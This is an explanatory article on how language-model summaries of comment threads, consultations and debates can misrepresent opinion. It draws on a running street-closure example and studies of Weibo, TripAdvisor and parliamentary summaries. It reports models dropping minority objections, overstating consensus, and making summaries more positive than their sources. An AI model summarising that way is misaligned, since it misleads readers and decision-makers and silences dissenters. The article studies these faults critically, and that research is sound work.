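# How language-model summaries of a discussion can bias the opinions and verdicts that follow

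## What a discussion summary does and where people rely on one

A discussion summary is a short text that stands in for a longer exchange of opinions, such as a comment thread, a meeting or the replies to a public consultation. Clerks, moderators and journalists have long written these summaries. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce prose on request, now write many of them, often while the discussion is still open. People who arrive late can then read the summary before they comment, vote or rule. If it misrepresents the balance of opinion, it may shift their own opinions and decisions somewhat in the same direction.

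People want summaries because discussion threads are hard to read. Peters and Ziegele (2026), in *Through aggregation to deliberation?*, describe comment sections that often run to hundreds or thousands of entries per article, many of them repetitive, superficial or rude. Few people write comments, but far more read them and form opinions from them. These readers tend to pick out a few salient or extreme comments and come away with a skewed idea of the debate. Any criticism of summaries has to take this into account, since somebody who skips the summary of an 800-comment thread will probably read only the top five comments. Summaries can also inform readers. In an experiment with 643 participants, Peters and Ziegele found that summaries built around facts improved readers' factual knowledge more than summaries built around opinions or arguments.

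People rely on discussion summaries in many settings. Meta's AI summarizes the comments under Facebook posts, and Social Media Today describes similar features at YouTube and X. Apple generates summaries of the user reviews for apps in its App Store. In Google Meet, an assistant can list takeaways and decisions during a call and brief people who joined late, according to Google (2026). In public consultations such as citizens' assemblies, facilitators have to summarize what members say both during the discussion and afterwards, for policymakers and the public, as *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) explains. At UMA, a blockchain system whose token holders vote to settle disputes, voters can open a model-written summary of the debate, which UMA's *Discord Summaries* recommends for long or spammed threads. An overly positive summary of app reviews may cost a shopper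 a few dollars, but the people who read summaries of public consultations or UMA disputes may be the ones who decide the outcome.

### From comments to a verdict

The process starts with the source discussion, the full set of comments that the summary should represent. In the selection step, a person or program chooses which comments the model will work from. In the writing step, the summariser (the language model together with its instructions) turns those comments into a summary. Later participants read the summary before they comment, vote or decide. The discussion ends in a verdict, which may be a vote, a ruling or an allocation of money.

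*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which compares 18 models as summarisers of public opinion, has a compact notation for everything up to the finished text. Slightly adapted, it reads:

S = M(q, O′), where O′ ⊆ O

In this formula, q is the question under discussion, O = {o₁, …, oₙ} is the set of all opinions, O′ is the selected part of them, M is the summariser and S is the summary. Bias can enter through the selection of O′, which even a perfectly faithful M will carry into S, or through M itself, which can distort a fair selection if it summarises inaccurately.

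A summary can leave out most of a discussion. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* reports that summaries of trending hashtags on the Chinese platform Weibo drew on about nine posts each, out of an average of about 270. Apple's system first picks topics, mainly by popularity but also for balance and freshness, then extracts the most representative remarks on each topic and writes the summary from those. For app reviews this seems sensible, because a thousand complaints about the login screen deserve the space. In a dispute, the same rule makes the summary less likely to include a point that only one person has noticed.

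Although O′ is written as an unordered set, a model receives its comments in a sequence. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that when models summarise several news articles together, the summary is closer in meaning to whichever article came first. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also lists order bias among the faults of opinion summaries. So a summary of a thread sorted by date may favour people who commented early, and one of a thread sorted by likes may favour popular comments twice, first when comments are selected and again when the summary is written. Repeated runs on the same comments can also produce different texts, which is why the second paper ran every model three times on each set of opinions.

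### An example: closing a street to cars

Suppose the residents of a small town are debating online whether to close a street to cars, and will all vote on it a week later. So far 34 people have posted 40 comments. Eighteen supporters wrote 24 of them, including eight by just two enthusiasts. Ten opponents wrote one comment each, and another six people wrote one mixed comment each, mostly to suggest closing the street only at weekends.

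| Stance | Comments | Share of comments | People | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 24 | 60% | 18 | 53% |
| Against | 10 | 25% | 10 | 29% |
| Mixed | 6 | 15% | 6 | 18% |
| Total | 40 | 100% | 34 | 100% |

Supporters write about noise and children's safety, while opponents write mostly about parking and deliveries. Only one person in the thread, an opponent, mentions that ambulances use the street.

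Here are two summaries of this discussion.

> **Summary A.** Comments run 24 to 10 in favour of closing the street. Supporters look forward to less noise and a safer place for children. Some opponents worry about parking.

> **Summary B.** Residents are split. Of the 34 who commented, 16 oppose the closure or have reservations. One points out that ambulances use the street, and others worry about parking and deliveries. Supporters hope for less noise.

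Every factual statement in both summaries is true. Summary A counts comments, so it includes each of the two enthusiasts several times, and it leaves out the mixed comments and any mention of ambulances. Summary B counts people, but it groups the six undecided residents with the opponents and opens the case against the closure with a remark that one person made. Someone who read only A would expect the closure to pass easily, while someone who read only B might think the plan was in trouble.

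B has the advantage of including the ambulances, but supporters outnumber opponents by 18 to 10, so "split" comes close to false balance, the presentation of a lopsided discussion as an evenly divided one. Only one person in 34 made the ambulance remark, so a summary that allots space in proportion to support would give it about three per cent of the text and will tend to shrink it or drop it. If the remark is correct, however, it may be the most important sentence in the thread. A summary meant to help people decide well should probably lead with it.

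The selection step can exclude the ambulance comment before any model writes a word. If the summariser receives ten of the 40 comments at random, the ambulance comment will be missing three times out of four. If the summariser receives the ten most-liked comments instead, the odds depend on how many people liked an objection to a popular plan.

### Misrepresentation, changed minds and changed verdicts

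Three questions about bias in a summary need different evidence: whether the summary misrepresents the discussion, whether its readers change their minds, and whether the verdict changes. People who write about biased summaries often treat these questions as one.

Misrepresentation is a relation between S and O, and researchers can measure it without studying how anyone reacts to the text. They can run a classifier over both or ask people whether a summary covers their own view. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on a question and then rated a summary of other people's opinions on the same question. They rated it from 1 to 5 on representativeness (how well it captured their own opinion), informativeness, neutrality and fitness for policy use.

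Finding out whether a summary changes minds requires evidence about its readers, ideally from an experiment that randomly assigns some people to see the summary and others not to. A reader may change their opinion, hold the same opinion with more confidence, or only write differently, and these effects need not occur together. As an example of the last effect, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) found in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* that summaries raised the quality of users' comments.

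The verdict also depends on the margin and the voting rule. Suppose a hundred residents vote on closing the street and a simple majority decides. If 60 would have voted for closure, a summary has to turn eleven supporters into opponents to produce a majority against it. If 51 would have, it has to turn only two. A summary with the same influence on individual readers can therefore change the outcome of one vote but not another.

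A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. The Weibo researchers found that summaries were more positive than the posts they summarised, but found no significant change in the sentiment of later posts. Conversely, a fully accurate summary of the street debate would tell many residents about the ambulances for the first time, and some of them would change their vote for that reason. This counts as steering in the broad sense of any shift in opinions or verdicts caused by the summary or the summariser, intended or not, but few people would object to it. The worrying cases are those in which readers change their minds because of something the discussion does not support, or because of which side seems to be winning.

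### Conformity, anchoring and framing

Most of the reasons to expect a summary to shift readers' opinions predate language models. One is conformity, the tendency to shift one's opinion towards what the majority appears to think. In the best-known demonstration, in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch seated one real participant among six to eight actors and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched another in length. On some rounds the actors all gave the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants erred in 36.8 per cent of those rounds. In Franzen and Mader's own replication in Bern, with 210 people, the figure was 33 per cent, and it fell to 25 per cent when correct answers earned money. When they asked political questions instead, such as whether trade unions should have more power, 38 per cent of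 the answers conformed.

People usually read summaries alone, without a group to embarrass them, so Asch's result may not transfer. Two later experiments come closer to this situation. In the first, Muchnik et al. (2013), *Social Influence Bias*, users of a news site saw other people's opinions of a comment only as a rating. The researchers changed ratings at random for five months, across 101,281 comments according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. An artificially raised comment was 32 per cent more likely to get a positive vote from the next viewer, and its final rating was 25 per cent higher on average. Lowered ratings had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them. The upward herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

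Part of this effect could have come from turnout, if raised comments attracted more generous voters. Taylor (2013), one of the experimenters, explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the team observed the same users repeatedly, so they could separate turnout from changed opinion, and that changed opinion was a significant part of the result. It is less clear how far the result generalises. *Culling the herd* (2016), an experiment on a video-on-demand service, suggests that herding is weaker where consumers have outside information about quality, though its explanation is tentative. By that reasoning, people who live on the street in question should be harder to sway than people across town who have never parked there.

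The other experiment is closer still, because on some questions its participants saw what was, in effect, a summary. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in isolated cubicles and paid them for accurate guesses about facts such as the population density of Switzerland. Each student guessed five times per question. Between guesses, the students saw the average of their group of twelve on two of the six questions, all twelve estimates on another two, and nothing about the others' guesses on the last two. Seeing either the average or all the estimates made the guesses more similar and the students more confident, but it did not make the group significantly more accurate.

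This follows from an identity that Lorenz and colleagues cite, in which the squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. When people converge, the variance shrinks, and the members' average squared error can shrink by the same amount without changing the group's error.

Their data also show that an accurately calculated average can describe almost nobody's opinion, much as a count of 24 comments overstates 18 supporters. Switzerland had 184 people per square kilometre, and the median first guess was 130, but the mean was 2,644 because a few enormous guesses raised it. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in all and found that whether social influence does damage depends on how the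 initial guesses are distributed and how centralised the network between the people is.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first information one meets when judging or writing, and it doesn't require a majority. *Anchoring and Adjustment*, on Read the Sequences, retells the classic demonstration, in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 per cent among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65, although everyone could see that the wheel was irrelevant to the question. A "24 to 10" in the opening line of a summary is at least somewhat relevant, so it could anchor even readers who distrust it.

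Framing concerns how the same facts are presented. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, explanation, moral judgement or remedy. Tversky and Kahneman showed in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981) that rewording a problem shifts people's preferences in predictable ways. Entman retells their example of a disease that threatens 600 people, in which 72 per cent chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22 per cent chose the identical option when it was described as 400 people dying. Entman adds that omissions may guide an audience as much as inclusions do. This fits Summary A well, because its most consequential feature is that it leaves out the ambulance.

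Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, applied the idea to model-written summaries. They had four models, all small or old by now, summarise news interviews and product reviews, and used a classifier to label each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The labels differed in 21.86 per cent of cases, which is a measure of misrepresentation. For the effect on readers, they relied on the earlier psychology research and assumed that a change of framing has an impact. Entman is more cautious, arguing that a frame researchers detect in a text may or may not influence readers, depending on what they already believe.

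## How summaries leave out minority opinions

A resident who reads only Summary A of the street debate cannot tell that it leaves out the point about ambulances. The person who raised that point could complain, but only after seeing the summary. Because omissions are hard to spot one summary at a time, researchers look for them by comparing many summaries with their sources.

### Why compression favours repetition

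The street thread contains six main points: noise, children's safety, parking, deliveries, closing the street only at weekends, and ambulances. If the summary has room for five and the summariser picks those that cover the most people, it will leave out ambulances, because several people made each of the other points. The ambulance comment's proportional share of a 60-word summary is less than two words, so the summariser has to either give it several times its share or leave it out.

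The same thing happens with averages. Let rᵢ be how well a summary captures person i's opinion, from 0 to 1, and judge the summary by the mean over all n people:

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Leaving out a point that only one person made lowers R by at most 1/n, which is about 0.03 in a thread of 34 people and 0.001 in a consultation of 1,000. A summariser that selects points to keep R high will nearly always include one that ten people made instead, and anyone who checks summaries by R will hardly notice the omission.

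Language-model summaries often look as if the model had been told to maximise R, although it hasn't. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, attribute this to the way summarisers combine opinions. Many systems treat frequency as a sign of importance, and language models tend to average conflicting reviews into an agreement that doesn't exist. In the film reviews they studied, critics contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as plot or pacing, for about 40 per cent of films. Some strong models, including GPT-5, handled the disagreement reasonably well, while smaller or differently trained ones did much worse. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) adds that models overweight majority views when nobody controls the mix of opinions they receive. The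 street thread is an uncontrolled mix of this kind, with eight comments from two enthusiasts.

The ambulance comment is a factual claim, unlike a critic's dislike of the pacing, so it can be true even if only one person makes it. Psychologists create this situation in hidden-profile tasks, where the best choice depends on facts that are each known to only one member of the group.

### DeliberationBank and DeliberationJudge

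The most detailed measurements of how summaries leave out minority opinions come from DeliberationBank, the dataset behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*. Five of its ten questions have two sides and ask about tariffs, government health insurance, compulsory vaccination and quarantine in epidemics, refugees, and real names on social media. The other five are open-ended and ask about tipping, how AI has changed people's lives, cuts to academic funding, internet influencers, and the rapid replacement of phones. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, giving 3,000 in all. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of subsets of these opinions. A separate pool of people provided the 4,500 human judgements, six per summary. Each person rated one summary on the four dimensions, from representativeness to fitness for policy use, and compared it with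 another summary on the same question.

The researchers wanted to test 18 models on every question, with eleven input sizes from 10 to 300 opinions and three runs each. Checking every summary against every opinion that went into it would have meant judging almost 700,000 opinion-summary pairs, far too many for human raters. They therefore trained DeliberationJudge, a small language model that takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts how that person would rate the summary on each of the four dimensions. They trained it on 3,600 of the human judgements and tested it on the other 900.

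On the test set, DeliberationJudge's scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with the human ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the next best judge, the general-purpose model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This lead is partly due to how little help the general models had. When GPT-5 received five worked examples, it reached 0.42 on representativeness, compared with 0.50 for DeliberationJudge. DeliberationJudge is also smaller and much faster, taking about 0.03 seconds per pair, while most of the others take more than eight. Judging one pair at a time, it would finish the whole job in about six hours instead of two months.

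Scores averaged across the four dimensions ranged from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, to 0.622 for GPT-5-Mini. Newer models have since overtaken all 18, so the ranking matters less than the patterns they share. One shared pattern is that scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The paper interprets this as a failure to use larger inputs, but it might also mean that later opinions mostly repeat earlier ones.

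A sample of 100 opinions is too small to reliably include rare views. If one person in a hundred holds a view, a random sample of 100 people will miss it 37 per cent of the time, and a sample of 300 will miss it 5 per cent of the time. The difference would barely affect the average score, for the same reason that the ambulances barely affect R.

### Two definitions of a minority

To study minority opinions directly, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI has changed people's lives. They defined a minority opinion in two ways. In the first, participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and those who said yes counted as a minority. In the second, a program converted each opinion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then flagged the opinions that were far from the rest.

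For either definition, the gap is the average representativeness score of everyone else minus that of the minority:

Δ = r̄(others) − r̄(minority)

A positive Δ means that the summaries capture minority opinions less well. The researchers also computed Δ for randomly chosen groups of the same size, where it should be close to zero.

People rated summaries from 1 to 5, but the researchers converted the comparisons between summaries to a wider scale, from −1 to 7, and then rescaled that range to the 0 to 1 scale used in the results. One rating point is therefore worth 0.125, and ratings from 1 to 5 cover only 0.25 to 0.75. The last column of the table converts the gaps back to rating points.

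| Group compared with everyone else | Gap on the 0 to 1 scale | Gap in rating points (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described minority, tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| Self-described minority, AI | about 0.02 | about 0.16 |
| Statistically unusual opinions | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.24 to 0.32 |
| Random groups | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

When the researchers extended the statistical test to all ten questions, with 300 opinions per question, the average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for random groups.

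Few people fit both definitions. In the street debate, all ten opponents of the closure might say that most residents disagree with them. But most of them write about parking and deliveries in much the same words, so a program that looks for unusual texts would miss them and flag the ambulance comment. It would also flag a supporter who wanted the street closed to protect the local bats, even though that person is on the winning side. Self-description also depends on a guess about what the whole country thinks, which may be wrong, whereas the program compares each opinion only with the others in the collection.

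The ambulance comment is a minority opinion mainly in the statistical sense of being the only text of its kind. A program that flags unusual texts will also flag jokes, misunderstandings and off-topic remarks, most of which a good summary should leave out. Some of the 0.03 to 0.04 may therefore be justified. This justification is weaker for the self-described minority on tariffs, many of whom presumably held an ordinary but unpopular position.

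The paper attributes the larger gap on tariffs to how few minority responses that question received. The type of question may matter too. People can be for or against tariffs, so a summary that reports the prevailing view may contradict those who disagree. When asked how AI has changed their lives, people can consider themselves unusual and still find their experience in the summary.

### How much the gaps matter

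The gap of 0.08 on tariffs slightly exceeds the difference of 0.072 in overall score between the best and the worst of the 18 models. Calling oneself a minority on that topic could therefore disadvantage a participant about as much as replacing the best summariser with the worst, although the comparison is rough because the overall score averages all four dimensions. The gap of 0.02 on AI is small.

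Averages also hide how the loss is spread. A gap of 0.64 rating points could mean that everyone in the minority is slightly less satisfied with the summary, or that four in five are as satisfied as everyone else while the remaining fifth find none of their opinions in it and rate it 1 instead of 4. A council could probably accept mild dissatisfaction across the minority, but if the summary leaves out the opinions of a fifth of them, the council may decide without hearing their objections.

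All these gaps are calculated from DeliberationJudge's predictions, because the minority participants did not rate the summaries themselves. A correlation of 0.50 on representativeness means that the predictions account for about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings, which is far too little to tell whether a particular person feels represented. The predictions may be accurate enough for averages over hundreds of people, because random errors mostly cancel. The random groups suggest that they did, since noise that produces gaps of 0.002 between those groups is unlikely to produce a gap of 0.03.

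Systematic errors in the judge's scores would not average out. If the judge gives low scores to opinions in unusual wording, even when the summary covers them, it will exaggerate the gap for statistically unusual opinions. But models trained on noisy ratings tend to predict scores close to the average, which would make real gaps look smaller. The random groups can't rule out either error, since they contain ordinary and unusual opinions in the usual proportions. Asking a few hundred self-described minority participants to rate the summaries would do much to settle whether the judge makes these errors.

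There are two more reasons for caution about DeliberationJudge. Its rank correlation with human representativeness ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 on two questions outside its training set, about phones in schools and flexible work, so a town that ran it on its street debate would learn little from the result. Its ranking of five models on representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, but a random ranking would do at least that well about one time in six.

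The direction of the gap is fairly credible, but its size is much less so. Averaged across the ten questions, the gap for statistically unusual opinions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model tested, a surprisingly narrow range. It would probably vary more if weak models were the main cause. The task itself is a more likely cause, because the models were prompted for an "overall summary" of the comments, with no mention of minority views. Requiring summaries to include every distinct objection might therefore help more than using a better model.

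### Does the order of comments matter?

The earlier abstract of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also reported that the order in which the model received the comments biased its summaries. The current version still lists order bias among its contributions, but its test doesn't support the claim. The researchers had GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarise the first 500 and then all 1,000 opinions on each of the two minority questions, and plotted representativeness against position in the list. The curves fluctuated without a consistent trend, and the paper concludes that position is not a major source of bias in its setting. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeated the earlier abstract's claim in September.

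Order does seem to matter in summaries of parliamentary debates. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original speech. The reconstruction fails if the summary omits a speaker or credits their argument to somebody else.

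In general, the summaries represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate least well. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, two small models, left many of them out entirely. Two Claude models favoured early speakers, and speaking order affected GPT-5's summaries least. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the bias. The Claude summaries also kept more of what left-of-centre parties said than of what other parties said. This happened mainly through omission, so a reader who checked each sentence of the summary against the transcript might find nothing wrong.

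The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. When 1,000 people comment on tariffs, a summary can represent the comment in position 500 well because somebody in position 20 wrote much the same thing. Cunningham and colleagues require the summary to credit each speaker by name, so one speech can't stand in for another. Parliamentary speeches are also longer and fewer than survey comments, which makes them more like the news articles in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, where order also mattered. A dissenter in a long debate may therefore be at a disadvantage both because nobody repeats the argument and because it appears in the middle of the transcript. Sorting the street thread by date probably matters less, except perhaps for the ambulance comment, which no other comment can represent.

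### Dissent in meetings

There is less evidence about meetings. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) lists the selective omission of dissenting views among the failures that standard automated judges miss when they assess meeting assistants. The team, at Microsoft, built a system that searches for questions an assistant will answer badly and uses each failure to decide where to look next. On 20 meeting transcripts, the system exposed faults in 5.2 per cent of GPT-5.2-chat's answers, 10.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's and 15.3 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's. The search targets weak spots, so these figures are not ordinary error rates. In an ablation, random questions exposed faults 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 7.1 per cent for the search.

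The assistants in that experiment answered questions rather than writing summaries. Over 60 per cent of their faults were overconfident paraphrases, unjustified quantities or remarks credited to the wrong speaker. Each of these can misrepresent a dissenter even when the assistant includes their remark. If Maria said that she could "maybe live with" a street closure and the assistant reports that she supports it, readers will count her as a supporter and miss her reservations.

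*Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) tests summaries and counts 2,200 missing points across 680 evaluations, or about three per evaluation. But the total combines all omissions, so an omitted deadline counts the same as an omitted objection. Neither benchmark reports how many objections the summaries leave out. Measuring that would require marking the objections in each transcript beforehand and then checking which ones appear in the summary.

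### Simulated groups that agree too easily

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed the discussions of 100 human groups with language models as the participants. The groups had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated participant started with the answer that one real participant had given before the discussion. After the models talked, Shao compared how often the human and simulated groups ended in full agreement.

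Of the 45 human groups in which every member posted, 51.1 per cent reached full agreement. The simulated groups did so 85.2 per cent of the time with a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 95.6 per cent in reasoning mode. Across all 100 groups, the human figure was 24 per cent, which exaggerates the contrast because about a fifth of the human participants never posted. The scoring kept their last recorded answer, so one silent member could prevent a group from counting as unanimous.

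Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. When Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, the reasoning-mode groups still agreed 98.7 per cent of the time, and 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

The experiment tests only simulated discussion, because none of these models summarised anything. A model playing a participant has to settle on an answer and can change it to agree with the others, while a summariser only has to report what people wrote. The gap of 34 to 44 percentage points is therefore not an estimate of how much a summary would overstate agreement.

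The evidence is mixed even for simulated discussion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that models lost relevant facts as they talked and took much less varied stances than people in real social media discussions. In *Can LLMs deliberate?*, model groups voiced fewer perspectives than human groups (6.5 against 18.8), but their views diverged during the discussion, while human views converged. Shao also reports too little convergence on a subjective task, and deciding whether to close a street is more like a subjective task than a logic puzzle.

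The results matter more directly to anyone tempted to replace a real consultation with a simulated one. Simulated residents could argue about noise and parking, but they would not know that ambulances use a particular street unless somebody told them.

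## How summaries become more positive than the discussion

A summary can mention every point in a discussion and still misrepresent how the participants feel. Suppose an opponent of a street closure writes that she is furious because her elderly mother can't walk from the nearest car park. The summary reads, "some residents would welcome further discussion of access". Because it includes her objection without her anger, a councillor who reads it may think a minor adjustment would satisfy her.

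*CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, uses the term "positivity bias" for the tendency of model-written text to sound more positive than human writing. In an argument, a change of tone could turn a case against something into a case for it. Researchers usually look for the bias by scoring sentiment with a program, because hundreds of thousands of comments are too many to rate by hand. The results therefore depend heavily on how well the program scores different kinds of text.

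### Selection and writing on Weibo

*Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, the largest of these studies, examined Weibo's summaries of trending hashtags. The researchers could identify the posts behind each summary, so they could measure the selection step and the writing step separately. They collected all 2,421 hashtags that trended in November 2024 and had a summary, along with the posts under each hashtag from three days before its last appearance on the trending list to three days after. A classifier gave every text a sentiment score, typically between -2 and 2.

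| Texts | Number | Mean sentiment | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 644,485 | 0.39 | |
| Selected posts | 22,172 | 0.45 | +0.06 |
| Summaries | 2,421 | 1.04 | +0.59 |

The researchers averaged the posts within each hashtag first, so that a few huge hashtags would not dominate the means. The writing step contributes about nine tenths of the total rise of 0.65.

The main statistical test of the selection step is much weaker than it looks. For each hashtag, the researchers tested whether the sentiment of all its posts differed from the average of the selected ones. The difference was significant for 1,939 hashtags, or 80 per cent, while they expected about 5 per cent by chance. But the test treats the selected posts' average as fixed, although it comes from only about nine posts and would vary a lot even if Weibo picked them at random.

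By a rough calculation, most of the 1,939 significant results would probably have appeared even if Weibo had chosen the posts at random. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores under one hashtag, the average of nine random posts will typically differ from the hashtag's true average by about σ/3. With 266 posts, the mean number per hashtag, any gap larger than about 0.12σ counts as significant in the test. Random selection would therefore produce a "significant" difference about 70 per cent of the time, or slightly more than half the time with 100 posts.

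The researchers also measured how much the whole distribution of scores differed between the selected posts and all posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average divergence was 0.66, significantly above a threshold of 0.5. This is weak evidence of a biased selection, because nine scores can't reproduce the spread of 266, so random selections would diverge too. There is also no obvious reason to set the threshold at 0.5.

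The difference between the means, 0.45 against 0.39, is better evidence, because luck should mostly cancel out over 2,421 hashtags. Even if the scores under each hashtag were as spread out as possible on the scale from -2 to 2, random selection would rarely shift the overall mean by more than about 0.03. Weibo's system seems to select slightly more positive posts than random selection would.

The evidence that the writing step makes Weibo's summaries more positive comes from a more suitable test. For each summary, the researchers subtracted the average score of the selected posts from the summary's score, then averaged these gaps across hashtags. The average gap was 0.59, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.62. The reported statistics also imply that the gaps had a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the gaps follow a bell curve, roughly one summary in five scored lower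 than the posts it was based on.

The Weibo researchers offer two explanations. They noticed that the system tends to select posts by influential users, such as verified institutions and accounts with many followers. They also point to the Chinese government's long-standing promotion of "positive energy" online, which may shape how companies train and instruct their models. The first explanation applies only to the selection step, which accounts for 0.06 of the 0.65. The second could apply to both steps, but the study has no direct evidence for it. Researchers could test it fairly easily by giving the same selected posts to several models from other countries.

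### How sentiment scores mislead

The rise of 0.59 comes from comparing short posts, full of slang and emojis, with a paragraph of formal prose. A classifier may score formal prose as more positive even when its content is the same. It may also misread sarcasm in posts, so that a summary that correctly reports mockery appears to have changed the tone. The Weibo researchers used a ready-made classifier and describe its performance on sentiment tasks as satisfactory, but that doesn't show that it scores posts and summaries by the same standard. They could check by having people write careful summaries of the same posts and scoring those too. If the human summaries also averaged about 1.04, the bias would lie in the classifier or in summarising itself, and Weibo's model would be no more biased than a human summariser.

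Combining many opinions into one text can also, by itself, make the result more positive. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared TripAdvisor's model-written summaries of 905 hotels in 21 American cities with 96,630 guest reviews. On a scale from -1 to 1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for hotels rated about 2.5 to 3 stars and shrank towards zero for hotels rated five. It was also wider for hotels with few reviews. Quan and Shen suggest that models trained to be helpful and safe default to positive language when the reviews contain little information. They argue that such summaries may count as deceptive under American consumer law.

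Their scores come from VADER, a widely used program that looks up the emotional value of each word and adds the values together. To keep the result between -1 and 1, VADER converts the sum x as follows:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

A text's score approaches 1 as it accumulates positive words, even if each sentence is only mildly positive. Suppose eight out of ten guests like a hotel. Each happy guest uses three positive words worth 2 points each, for a score of 0.84, and each unhappy guest uses three negative words worth -2 points each, for a score of -0.84. The reviews average 0.50. A proportional summary with eight of the positive words and two of the negative ones has a sum of 12, which gives it a score of 0.95.

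The summary in this example has the same balance of praise and criticism as the reviews, yet it scores as far more positive. If all ten guests liked the hotel, the gap would be only about 0.14. Quan and Shen's gap of 0.23, and its narrowing for the best hotels, could therefore come partly or even mostly from the formula. They list their reliance on VADER as a limitation. Scoring each sentence of a summary separately and averaging the results would remove much of the problem.

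Human readers have also found positivity bias without using a classifier, so faulty scoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychology experts read model-written summaries of interviews in which people described their lives. They found that the summaries presented events more positively than the people had experienced them and gave too little emphasis to emotionally weighty events. An interview with one person differs from a discussion among many, but the furious resident would complain about the same failure.

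### Summaries that tone down praise

Other evidence suggests that summaries sometimes make a text less positive. Alessa and colleagues compared summaries with the original news interviews and product reviews, and found changed sentiment in 21.86 per cent of cases. The revised version of the paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), reports 26.42 per cent. The increase comes from two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which the team added at a reviewer's request. These models changed the sentiment in about 36 per cent of cases on average, more often than the older models.

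The headline figures count changes in either direction, but Alessa and colleagues also report each direction separately for the original four models. Their results, averaged across those models, are as follows.

| | Product reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Summary more positive than its source | 8.2% | 13.6% |
| Summary more negative than its source | 11.8% | 10.2% |
| Total changed | 20.0% | 23.8% |

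In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. In interviews, it was from negative to neutral, although changes from neutral to negative were nearly as common. Only about 4 per cent of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. These models seem to have toned down strong opinions at least as often as they made the text more positive. Toning down opinions can still favour one side. If most people who feel strongly about the street closure oppose it, a summary that tones everyone down will mainly make the opposition look weaker.

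This doesn't contradict the Weibo result. Each of Alessa and colleagues' summaries covers a single review or interview, while each Weibo summary combines several posts, and the models, languages and scoring methods also differ. Flattening alone can't explain the Weibo summaries, because the selected posts were already fairly close to neutral and the summaries were further from it. The two studies give little reason to assume that every summariser makes every kind of text more positive.

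The sentiment labels, which came from GPT-4o-mini, are another source of error. When Alessa and colleagues checked that model against the star ratings of 500 reviews, it was right 92 per cent of the time. If its errors on a review and on the summary of that review were independent, it would give the two texts different labels about 15 per cent of the time even when their sentiment was the same. Three of the four original models appeared to change the sentiment of 14.5 to 16 per cent of reviews. The errors are probably not independent, because a confusing review tends to have a confusing summary, so some of these changes are presumably real, but the figures do not show how many.

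In one of the paper's examples, a customer praises a tablet's apps and appearance, complains about its storage and battery, then says they are returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentions some of the praise, then the complaints and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the summary counts as distorted. But a shopper would probably most want to know that the customer is returning the tablet, and the summary makes that clear.

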